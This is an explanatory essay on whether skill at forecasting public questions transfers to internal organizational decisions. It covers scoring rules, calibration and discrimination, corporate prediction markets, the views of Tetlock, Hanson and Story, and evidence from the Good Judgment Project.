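# Does forecasting skill on public questions carry over to decisions inside organizations?

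## Public questions, internal questions and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing the available evidence, usually when there is too little past data to rely on a statistical model alone. Websites collect such forecasts from thousands of people, score them once the outcome is known, and publish rankings. Researchers now rank AI systems in the same way. An organization that wants forecasts of its own affairs might choose the person or AI system at the top of such a ranking. How sensible that is depends on how much forecasting its internal questions has in common with forecasting public ones.

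A public question, such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates by June?", is posted on an open platform with fixed wording, a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. An internal question, such as "Will our new product ship by June?", concerns one organization's own affairs, and the answer depends partly on information that outsiders lack.

### What changes inside an organization

Anyone can see the evidence on interest rates, such as inflation figures, speeches by the bank's governors and bond prices. The decisive fact about the product may be a supplier's late part or a failed test, which perhaps only a few people know about. Forecasters with access to such facts are insiders, and those without it are outsiders.

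Few people can therefore say much about the product, and firms often restrict who may forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries in which employees bet on company outcomes. Ford admitted only staff from marketing, engineering and vehicle design. Google let every employee trade but kept some projects off the market because information about them had to stay within small teams. Its markets still covered more than 60 percent of the company's quarterly goals. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report for the lending company Upstart, note that public markets draw self-selected traders from a huge pool, whereas a firm can draw only on its own staff, few of whom have practice thinking in probabilities.

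Internal questions are also hard to word precisely. A product launch can mean shipping to one pilot customer, to one country or to everyone, with or without the feature that the sales team promised. Google avoided this problem by basing its markets on goals that already contained a number or a date, such as how many people would use Gmail at the end of a quarter. Ford wanted to know which new car features would be popular, so it had employees bet on whether interest in a focus group would pass a set threshold. This gave a quick, clear answer to a somewhat different question. Yagudin and colleagues rank question-writing among the main obstacles because a useful question must be about something that employees know about and managers are unsure how to act on, and it must be precise enough to have a clear answer.

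Central banks publish their meeting dates well ahead, but managers can move a product deadline. If a deadline moves from June to September, somebody has to decide whether the old question counts as a No or whether a new one replaces it. Some internal matters have no natural date for judging them. Whether a hire "worked out" may have one answer after six months and another after three years.

People who forecast interest rates on a public website usually have no say in setting them, whereas employees have a stake in the product they are forecasting. Cowgill and Zitzewitz give two reasons to expect employees' forecasts to lean towards optimism: staff may want their project to look healthy to management, and people tend to join firms whose prospects they believe in. Employees, and anyone who reads their forecasts, may also be able to change the outcome. At Google, a goal to hire a senior executive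 had failed for six quarters running, and traders in the internal market had rated its chances as very poor. A senior executive discussed those odds at a company meeting and announced changes to the plans for the team and to the type of candidate. Google met the goal that quarter. This anecdote can't show that the market caused the change, but it does illustrate a scoring problem, because an employee who had again bet against the hire would have lost money even if the earlier pessimism had prompted the fix.

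Sometimes a forecast leads to a decision that prevents the event it was about. If managers read a 15% forecast and cancel the product, nobody will learn whether 15% was right. The usual remedy is a conditional question, which asks what will happen if some other event or decision occurs, such as "If we fund the product, will it ship by June?" When the condition isn't met, administrators of the forecasting site Metaculus cancel the question and nobody receives a score. Organizers of conditional prediction markets reverse the trades. The organization therefore scores forecasts only on the projects it went ahead with, which are likely to be the ones that looked best beforehand. Ford avoided this problem by showing every proposed feature to a focus group, whatever its price in the prediction market.

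These differences come in degrees. Ford also ran markets on weekly sales of particular models. These were close to public questions, since the sales figures arrived every week under a fixed definition, but not everyone could see them. Users of the betting site Manifold post questions such as whether they will go to the gym that day, which anyone can see but which otherwise resemble internal questions. Metaculus lets users create private questions, share them with up to 19 others and decide the answers themselves, but keeps the results out of its rankings.

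### Public platforms and well-posed questions

One of the two main ways public platforms gather forecasts is to have each forecaster enter a probability, which they can revise until the question closes. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open both work this way. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Good Judgment Open belongs to the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The project called its top 2% of forecasters each year "superforecasters", and the company still recruits from the site.

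A prediction market, such as Polymarket or Kalshi, produces its probability through trade. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so someone who puts the chance at *p* expects an average payoff of *p* dollars. Traders who think the chance is higher than the price have a reason to buy, and those who think it is lower have a reason to sell, so the price should settle near their joint estimate. A price of $0.54 then represents a probability of 54%. Poor trading makes the price less reliable. Yagudin and colleagues point to inefficiencies in modern prediction markets, some of them glaring, and a market with a dozen participants has few people to correct a bad price.

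A corporate prediction market works the same way, with employees trading contracts on their own firm's outcomes. The contracts can cover quantities as well as yes-or-no events. For user numbers, Google had an expert divide the possible results into five ranges that looked equally likely, and sold a contract on each. Ford's sales contract paid an amount that rose linearly with the number of vehicles sold, so its price could be read as a sales forecast.

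Both kinds of platform need well-posed questions. Metaculus considers a question well-posed if a community of readers could agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome fits the question's terms. Its example of a bad question is "When will the United States collapse?"; a better one concerns the country's score in a named report for a named year. The resolution criteria are the written rule for deciding how a question came out, and Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. Administrators mark a question Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question failed to allow for them.

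Even on Metaculus, which is run by professionals, about 8% of questions are annulled, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their own system of AI agents drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after strict filtering, and they estimate that about 4% of those were still unusable. One well-worded question failed because a US government shutdown stopped publication of the data. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average. A company that writes its own questions, without editors or a neutral administrator, should expect to lose a larger share of them to such problems.

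The platforms' users also choose what to forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport. They also reproduce a count from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores AI systems alongside people, in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Questions like these do not resemble a product launch, and a high rank on them is mainly evidence of skill on similar questions.

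### The Brier score

The most common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the questions.

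Squaring the error makes an honest forecast the best strategy. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Metaculus uses another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Under this rule, the penalty for a wrong forecast of 99.9% is one and a half times the penalty for a wrong forecast of 99%.

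Some studies add up the squared errors for both outcomes, the event happening and not happening, so their scores run from 0 to 2. The same 70% forecast then scores 0.18. The tournament that the Good Judgment Project won used this version, which is easy to confuse with the 0 to 1 version. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the two-sided formula for a 60% forecast that came true but prints the result as 0.16 instead of 0.32. Recent work on AI forecasters generally uses the 0 to 1 version, so a comparison between a human score from 2015 and an AI score from 2026 can be off by a factor of two.

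ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100% × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100%, and one who always answers 50% scores 50%. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%, which does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of the questions right.

### Calibration and discrimination

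A single Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely, about 30% occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard way of taking the score apart:

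Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes of the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. For yes-or-no questions on the 0 to 1 scale, it equals *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of events that happened.

Suppose a firm has ten products in development and three ship on time. One forecaster knows the firm's record and says 30% for every product. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have zero discrimination, and their Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A colleague says 60% for five of the products, including the three that ship, and 0% for the other five. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, since three of the five shipped, but their Brier score is 0.12, which is better because lower scores are better. The 0.09 difference comes entirely from discrimination, which is the part a manager can use to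 see which launches need help.

Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but plainly more useful. Their Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

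Calibration and discrimination probably carry over to internal questions to different degrees. An outsider who knows how often similar projects run late can be calibrated from the first day, but predicting which projects will be late may require facts that outsiders lack.

### Why scores from different questions do not compare

In the example above, a forecaster with no special insight scored 0.21 because 30% of the products shipped on time. At a firm where 5% of projects fail, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 and looks much more skilled. Paleka and colleagues consider a set of 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is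 better. Which forecaster a company would rather employ depends on whether it worries more about rare disasters or toss-ups.

Differences between questions can affect scores far more than differences between forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variation in performance on ForecastBench to question difficulty. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven leading AI models three sets of 40 questions. Differences between questions explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in scores, while differences between models explained between about 1% and 8%. Ordinary employees would surely differ more among themselves than these models do, but comparing average scores from two question sets may still reveal very little about the forecasters.

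Questions get easier as the answer approaches, and Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that a simple average of Brier scores rewards people who wait to make their first forecast. A project manager who forecasts in January should therefore not be ranked against a colleague who joins in May.

The cleanest way to compare forecasters is to have everyone answer the same questions on the same dates. Where forecasters pick their own questions, researchers can compare each forecast with others on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this for Good Judgment Open by subtracting the question's average score from each forecast's score and dividing by the spread. Metaculus publishes a Peer score based on the same principle. Relative scores can be manipulated, however. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021)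 describes a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and has them make bad forecasts on the same questions to improve their own relative score. When two groups share no questions, they can be compared only by statistically estimating how difficult the questions were. ForecastBench does this to compare today's AI systems with superforecasters who answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024. The company Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, objects that it is an extrapolation.

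Scores are even harder to compare between public and internal questions. A crowd's forecasts can show how hard a public question about interest rates is, but a firm cannot open an internal product question to the same crowd. If a forecaster scores 0.15 on a public platform and a worse 0.22 inside a firm, the two scores alone do not show whether the person forecast less well or the questions were harder.

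### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer is the extent to which accuracy on public questions predicts accuracy on internal ones. The transfer gap is the accuracy or usefulness lost when the same forecaster or method moves from public to internal questions. A "forecaster" here can be a person, a crowd whose forecasts are combined into one number, or an AI system. ForecastBench already scores all three on one scale.

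People who argue about transfer often mean different things by it. Some are asking whether a person who outperforms others on elections and interest rates, or an AI system that does well on a public benchmark, will also outperform others on product launches. This is a question about rank, and the answer can be yes even if everyone's scores are worse inside the firm.

Transfer of methods concerns whether techniques such as averaging many independent forecasts, running a market or training staff in probability also work inside organizations. A market might work well in a firm whose employees have never forecast before, and a gifted forecaster might do well in a firm where a market fails because too few people trade.

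Whether the value of forecasting carries over to decisions depends on what the organization does with the forecast. If a firm would delay its launch only when the chance of shipping on time fell below 40%, a better forecast that moves the figure from 80% to 90% would not change the decision. Yagudin and colleagues hold that a prediction market that alters no decisions will normally have negligible impact, however accurate it is. With the Google hiring goal, by contrast, an executive saw the poor odds and changed the plan, and it hardly mattered whether the odds were accurate to within ten points.

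## Three answers to the question and who gives them

People who write about forecasting in organizations mostly give one of three answers. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, and Paul Schoemaker, who advised it, think forecasting is a general skill, so firms should look for good forecasters, train their staff and score their forecasts. Robin Hanson, an economist who has been proposing prediction markets since 1990, thinks employees already know the facts their firm needs and the hard part is getting them to reveal those facts. Michael Story, who also worked on the Good Judgment Project, thinks accuracy is seldom what organizations lack, and he nearly always advises them against running their own forecasting tournaments.

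### Forecasting as a general skill

In their Harvard Business Review article *Superforecasting* (2016), Schoemaker and Tetlock draw on a tournament in which thousands of amateurs competed with trained intelligence analysts. They conclude that talented generalists often beat specialists, that training improves accuracy and that well-run teams beat individuals. They apply these lessons to questions inside organizations, such as how much revenue a promotion will bring in or whether a job candidate will perform well.

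They reason that the same few habits help on any uncertain question. Suppose a forecaster has to say whether a product will ship by June. The forecaster first looks up the base rate, meaning how often similar products shipped on time. The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to do this for project deadlines, because people who look only at the current project tend to underestimate how long it will take. Next, the forecaster breaks the problem into parts. If the supplier has an 80% chance of delivering on time, the tests a 70% chance of going well and the regulator a 90% chance of approving, the chance that all three happen is only about 50%, assuming they are independent. The forecaster then revises the figure as news comes in, and afterwards compares it with the outcome. Someone who has practiced this on elections should be able to do it for products, given reasonable estimates for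 each part.

Schoemaker and Tetlock recommend it only for some questions. Some are too easy to need judgment: a life insurer can set its premiums from mortality tables. Others are too hard for judgment to help, such as when the next revolutionary technology will come out of a Silicon Valley garage. In the "sweet spot" between them, a firm has some data and can do some analysis but still needs experienced judgment. Their examples are the commercial prospects of a drug in clinical trials and the value of a company that the firm might buy, which depends partly on whether the two sets of managers will get along. In a later MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Building a More Intelligent Enterprise*, they use the philosopher Karl Popper's terms to place the sweet spot between "clocklike" and "cloudlike" problems.

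They illustrate the sweet spot with a British bank that lost heavily in the early 1990s by lending to American cable companies. Its chief lending officer scored each bad loan on factors such as the type of client, the loan officer and the incentives at work, to see which best explained the size of the losses. The large losses were linked to weak checks on borrowers, who were in poor financial health or new to the bank. The bank tightened those checks and lost less. This is good evidence that a firm can learn from reviewing its own judgments. But nobody in the example had shown any skill on public questions beforehand, so it has little bearing on whether such skill carries over.

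The argument for spending money on this is that small advantages add up. Schoemaker and Tetlock note that a tennis player who wins 55% of the points will win more than 90% of best-of-three matches. They likewise expect a company that gets three decisions in five right to pull ahead of one that gets 2.8 in five right.

Schoemaker and Tetlock want firms to state every forecast as a number with a definition and a deadline. A manager would say a candidate has an 80% chance of meeting her sales targets within a year, instead of being "fairly sure" about her, as most would say now. They recommend that forecasting teams include at least one expert in the subject and outsiders willing to challenge the expert. They also want managers to review how a team reached its forecast, because a good score can be luck. Susquehanna, a trading firm, has its traders write down their reasons before each trade and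 bases bonuses partly on the quality of the reasoning. Schoemaker and Tetlock also suggest a "prediction bank", in which a firm stores its managers' forecasts and gives more weight in later decisions to people with good records.

In Schoemaker and Tetlock's figures from the Good Judgment Project, untrained volunteers were 36% more accurate than random guessing, trained volunteers 41%, teams of trained forecasters 44%, and elite teams of superforecasters 66%. Selecting people therefore produced a much larger gain than training them, but a firm can expect the same gain only if the people it selects are also accurate on its own questions. Schoemaker and Tetlock say the untrained volunteers performed about as well as most employees of high-quality companies, but this is an assumption, since the volunteers were answering questions about economics and geopolitics.

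Companies already sell forecasts on this basis. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* offers a network of nearly 200 professional superforecasters to answer clients' custom questions. It presents them as experts in forecasting, whatever their subject backgrounds. *Superforecasting in a nutshell*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an organization as large as the CIA has enough people and questions to find its own superforecasters, while a smaller one can hire people who have already proved themselves.

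The main weakness of the sweet-spot argument is that it sorts questions only by how predictable they are. Interest rates and the product launch both fall in the middle, but only the launch may depend on a failed test that three engineers know about. Being in the sweet spot doesn't show whether a generalist could forecast the launch well without knowing about that test. The comparison with tennis is also imperfect, because every point counts towards the match, while a better forecast matters only if it changes what the firm does. Schoemaker and Tetlock acknowledge that firms had tried little of their advice by 2016. They don't present it as proven, and they knew of no company that had followed all of it.

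### Drawing out what employees know

In *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007), Hanson starts with the firm's information and hardly mentions the forecaster's skill. He says companies are good at collecting whatever people will put on a form, such as customer complaints or basic market research. The most important information is harder to get, such as what sales would be at a different price, which projects will finish when, who would be good at which job, and what it would take to win a colleague's support for a change. Employees know many of the answers, but they also know that the answers are valuable. A manager who admits that a project is late may lose the project's budget, and one who learns that a rival's project is late may gain by keeping quiet. Hanson thinks managers spend much of their time coaxing such information out of each other, and he cites a survey in which they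 often found it easier to learn about competitors than about other divisions of their own firm.

A market gives people a reason to reveal what they know without having to say it. Suppose contracts on the June launch trade at $0.80, and an engineer who has seen the failed test puts the chance at 20%. She expects to make $0.60 on every contract she sells. As she sells, the price falls, and a manager watching it learns that somebody has bad news, without needing to know who it was or that engineers were the right people to ask. Hanson adds that people who know little tend to stay out of the market or lose money and leave, so the remaining traders tend to be better informed. CBS News reported that the management researcher Andrew McAfee has called such markets a kind of corporate truth serum because they let executives get around the bureaucracy and reach the people who know what is happening.

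Informed traders can drive others away from a public market, because nobody wants to bet against people who know the answer. Yagudin and colleagues repeat an experienced trader's story that a market on the first season of the television show *Survivor* collapsed once the production crew learned who had won. A firm can solve this problem by putting up the money itself. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), Hanson describes a prediction market as a way for an organization to buy information from the participants. If only three engineers know that a test failed, and only they trade, the firm still gets the information it paid for.

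Hanson wrote in 2007 that markets had been at least as accurate as the alternative in every known direct field comparison. Most of his examples come from public matters, such as orange juice futures against the National Weather Service and election markets against polls. Only one clearly involves a company forecasting its own sales. There is now more evidence from inside firms. In the three firms that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, the markets' squared error was up to 25% lower than the experts'.

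The most damaging objection is that markets may be weakest at the job Hanson gives them, which is gathering private information. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of experimental markets which found that the markets absorbed public information much better than private information. They also doubt that the small prizes in corporate markets will get people to reveal facts they would otherwise withhold. They argue that if an employee knows the truth and has no credible way of telling management, something is already wrong with how the company is organized.

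A second doubt is whether a market can work with only a few dozen employees and token prizes. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, argues that good design matters more than money or scale. He has run play-money markets for over twenty years. In one test, covering more than 200 American football games, he and two colleagues entered his market and the largest real-money market then operating in the US into a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. In markets like his, everyone starts with the same stake, so traders gain influence only by being right repeatedly. His results make small markets more plausible, but they come from public events such as football games and elections, so they don't show whether a launch market would draw out what the engineers know.

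The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Why don't more businesses use prediction markets?* (2006), on the blog Marginal Revolution, that these markets would make it too obvious that many managers cannot predict the future. He added that they would turn a large share of the staff into losers at work, where morale matters a great deal. Yagudin and colleagues also quote his worry that employees who have bet on a project's failure start hoping it fails.

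Hanson accepts part of this. He reports that company trials had mixed results. Some firms chose dull topics, some had too few traders, and some found the market only slightly better than what they already had. Front-line staff and top managers liked the idea more than middle managers did, and he says this is because middle managers have the most to lose when information spreads. The law is another obstacle. Employees who see a prediction market's price on a secret merger face legal limits on trading the company's shares, and managers have given this as a reason not to run markets on the most valuable questions.

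### Asking the questions that matter

Story sets out his objections in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments to organisations*, an essay from about the end of 2022. He thinks it is too flattering to forecasters to blame office politics or ignorance when firms do not adopt forecasting, as people usually do. He often hears from leaders who are keen to try it, and still advises against it.

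His central point is that a tournament needs players, and players want a fair contest. They like questions such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before a given date. The organization wants to know how worried it should be about North Korea, or what to do about it. Few questions suit both, and the organizer has to keep moving towards the kind players like to stop them leaving. Yagudin and colleagues show the same problem with "Who will control the US Senate?", where any clear rule on ties, independents and rebel senators may leave forecasters predicting an oddly narrow outcome.

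Forecasters in a tournament also answer only the questions somebody has thought to ask. Organizations most want warnings about problems they have not noticed, and by the time they can write a precise question about one, the warning may be too late. Similarly, Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) points out that a story must already be large before it attracts enough traders for a public market to produce useful probabilities.

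Story thinks a tournament mostly produces information about its participants. In his view, the lasting discovery of the Good Judgment Project was that consistently accurate forecasters exist, and he has hardly heard anyone mention its forecasts except as anecdotes. He compares tournaments to the ancient Olympics and medieval jousting. Beating the best wrestlers in Athens was a strong sign that a man would be useful in battle, but he would have been foolish to put down his sword and wrestle the Spartans. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Story found superforecasters well worth listening to on masks, vaccines and lockdowns, but he says most of their useful views appeared on Twitter, in private briefings and in group chats rather than on forecasting platforms. So he largely agrees with Tetlock that skilled forecasters stay good when the subject changes, but disagrees with him about how to use them.

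Cost and boredom add to the problem. Story estimates that a serious internal project costs six figures or more, mostly for staff, software and question-writing. Few people enjoy forecasting. A firm of 100,000 can rely on its hundred keenest employees, but a smaller firm may not have enough keen forecasters.

Yagudin and colleagues hold that a forecast matters only if it changes a decision, and they think that even forecasts on questions that sound important may not. Salespeople already have strong incentives to sell, so a better sales forecast may not raise sales. If a team would try to catch up on a late project anyway, a forecast that it will be late may change nothing. They add that when a forecast does improve a decision, the improvement can be worth less than the forecast costs. If 20 employees who earn between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a prediction market,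 their time costs the firm between $1,000 and $40,000.

Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland wrote the report together but reached different conclusions about what Upstart should do. Sempere argued that if internal markets were worth having, companies like Google and Microsoft, which had tried them, would still be using them. (Google later started a new one.) Yagudin was wary of the effect on morale but open to small tournaments among engineers and data scientists. Lifland suggested starting with whatever took the least staff time, and sending questions about the wider economy to public platforms. In *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, Lifland writes that a crowd's forecast does good only if someone writes a question whose answer would affect an important decision, the forecasts are accurate and trustworthy enough, and the decision-makers are willing to use them. Drawing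 on his own experience, he worries most about finding such questions, while Tetlock and Hanson concentrate on accuracy.

In 2026 aiechrl, a product strategist at a technology company who writes on the forum LessWrong, went further and argued that it is a category error to expect forecasts to identify what is relevant. That is generative work, which means coming up with the possibilities worth considering, whereas forecasting is evaluative, because it tests a possibility that somebody has already put forward. On this view, forecasters can keep getting more accurate without their forecasts becoming much more useful to the people who decide. A team might get an excellent forecast of its launch date while nobody asks whether its biggest customer is about to leave. aiechrl still uses forecasting at work to help product teams make decisions, alongside foresight methods, which explore several possible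 futures. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post by people at FutureSearch, makes a related case that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than the final number. FutureSearch sells a forecasting system that provides those reasons and models.

Marcus Abramovitch, the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, makes the bluntest version of the argument in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026). He estimates that effective altruist donors have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and he cannot find clear cases where it demonstrably improved decisions. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, answers in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that his organization has informed decisions at leading AI companies and government agencies but cannot publish most of the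 details. Someone from the Swift Centre, the forecasting organization where Story works, replied under Abramovitch's post that donors had paid for platforms and research but had never funded applying forecasts inside institutions. Both replies come from people who make their living from forecasting, and outsiders can't check the confidential cases. Rosenberg also says that the impact has fallen far short of what he hoped.

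A better answer to Story is that firms have already asked many of the questions they care about. They set launch dates, budgets and hiring targets, and they have to choose between known options. Hanson proposes asking conditional questions about those options. A firm could run one market on first-year sales if it launches in June and another on first-year sales if it waits until September. If the prices imply 40,000 and 55,000 units, the firm has a forecast for each date it is considering. Hanson told GiveWell that an aid organization could similarly compare projects by asking how much each would reduce deaths in a region. Rosenberg also finds conditional forecasts the most helpful kind for decision-makers, though he doubts that markets are a good way to get them. Story makes an exception for settings where people have strong reasons to lie, because penalties for being wrong drive out people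 who bluff, and Hanson would say that most companies are such settings.

None of this helps a firm notice a danger that nobody has raised. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which would weaken Story's objection about cost and let a firm ask many more questions. A person or system would still have to pick the few that matter.

### Where the three camps disagree

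Tetlock and Hanson disagree more than Tetlock and Story do about whether individual skill carries over from one subject to another. If the employees who were best at forecasting elections and interest rates were no better than their colleagues at forecasting the firm's own launches, Schoemaker and Tetlock's program would lose its most valuable part. Hanson's position would be unaffected, because the person who moves the market price on a launch may be a purchasing clerk who has never forecast anything else.

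The disagreement about private information is partly about what people write down. Schoemaker and Tetlock want an expert on every team and expect a skilled generalist to make good use of what the expert shares. Hanson expects the expert to hold back the facts that matter most. A superforecaster with a complete project file might match the engineers, but one with only the official status report might do no better than the base rate. Rosenberg hopes that organizations will give AI forecasters their confidential documents, but those forecasters would also lack whatever people didn't write down.

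Company incentives could distort even the forecasts of skilled, well-informed people. Schoemaker and Tetlock rely on leaders to protect the jobs and reputations of forecasters who bring bad news. Hanson relies on the market's reward for being right, which has to outweigh whatever an employee loses when the price falls. An engineer who could win $50 by selling, but would lose a $5,000 bonus if managers cancel the launch, has little reason to sell. Cowen doubts that managers would keep such a system running for long anyway.

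The last disagreement is over whether accuracy improves decisions. Schoemaker and Tetlock expect it to, as a small edge that grows over many choices. Hanson expects it to when the forecasting question is about the choice itself, but Story thinks such questions are rare in tournaments. Schoemaker and Tetlock also describe a case that is difficult for their view, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol, who had expertise and inside information, correctly warned that cold weather made a failure much more likely than usual. They advised against the launch, but the company overruled them.

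## Does a good forecaster stay good on a different kind of question?

Schoemaker and Tetlock's advice to firms assumes that people who forecast elections and interest rates well will also forecast product launches well. Researchers have mostly tested easier versions of this claim, such as whether people who forecast well one year do so the next, or whether experts stay accurate outside their specialty. In a harder test, superforecasters predicted the progress of AI less accurately than specialists did.

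### How the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five research teams, including the Good Judgment Project, recruited forecasters and competed to predict the same world events over four seasons. A typical question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Each season had more than 100 questions, which stayed open for about three months on average.

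The project calculated a Brier score for each person's latest forecast on every day a question was open. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of their peers, so people gained little by avoiding hard questions. At the end of each season of about nine months, the project invited the top 2% in each experimental group to become superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* doubts that skill changes sharply at the 2% cutoff, but adds that mostly the same people came out ahead several years in a row.

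### How long the advantage lasted

More than luck explains the top 2%'s results. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's own paper, reports that they stayed highly accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

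That 70% is hard to interpret because the superforecasters worked in elite teams, and part of their continued success may have come from having good teammates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of these teams shared more news and asked each other more questions than people in other groups did. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, give several explanations for the superforecasters' success. They were more open-minded than the average forecaster and did better on intelligence tests. They also answered more questions, revised their forecasts more often, and learned skills specific to the task, such as adjusting a probability when a question covers a longer period. A superforecaster who joined an organization would still be open-minded and probably diligent, but would no longer have the same team.

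Performance looks less consistent across the whole field of forecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between one season's rankings and the next among people who entered probabilities. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who finishes far above average one season will typically finish about 40% as far above it the next. Among people who traded in the project's prediction markets, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18.

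Other methods give higher figures. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found correlations of about 0.7 between seasons of the same tournament. They gave more weight to people who answered many questions, so part of the stability they measured comes from people taking part about as much in one season as in another. Atanasov and Himmelstein also split each person's questions at random into two halves of about 21 and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on the two. This figure estimates the reliability of a half's score, which is the share of the differences between people that reflects lasting skill rather than luck. It is probably higher than the figures between seasons because both halves cover the same period, when a person's effort and methods are much the same.

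The superforecasters included lawyers, pharmacists, photographers and mathematicians, and the topics ranged too widely for anyone to be a specialist in all of them, so Mellers and colleagues call them "super-generalists". But every question concerned world affairs, had a fixed deadline and could be researched from public sources, so these results are strong evidence about staying good at that kind of question.

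### Laboratory tests of judgment

Mellers and colleagues then looked at whether superforecasters were also better at tasks that involved no forecasting. They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first included 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second included 67, 90 and 186 respectively. The regular forecasters had entered the same tournament but worked alone and without training in probability. The undergraduates had no forecasting experience.

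In one task, participants put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" in an imaginary intelligence report, giving a best estimate and the lowest and highest plausible readings. The researchers treated a narrow range as a sign of consistency. In the second survey, superforecasters' range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, against 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. Superforecasters were no better than anyone else on another measure of consistency, whether a phrase kept the same meaning when the event changed. Mellers and colleagues also measured "discrimination", the distance between a person's numbers for "almost impossible" and "almost certain", which was larger for superforecasters. Unlike the discrimination that enters a Brier score, this measure doesn't depend on what actually happens.

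The surveys also tested coherence, which means following the rules of probability. In one problem, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is only about 8%, because there are so many more healthy women that most positive results come from them. Of the superforecasters, 40% gave the right answer to within a percentage point, compared with 18% of regular forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Superforecasters also did clearly better on the other four problems of this kind. More of them knew the rule, but those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as everyone else who did, so their intuitions weren't noticeably better.

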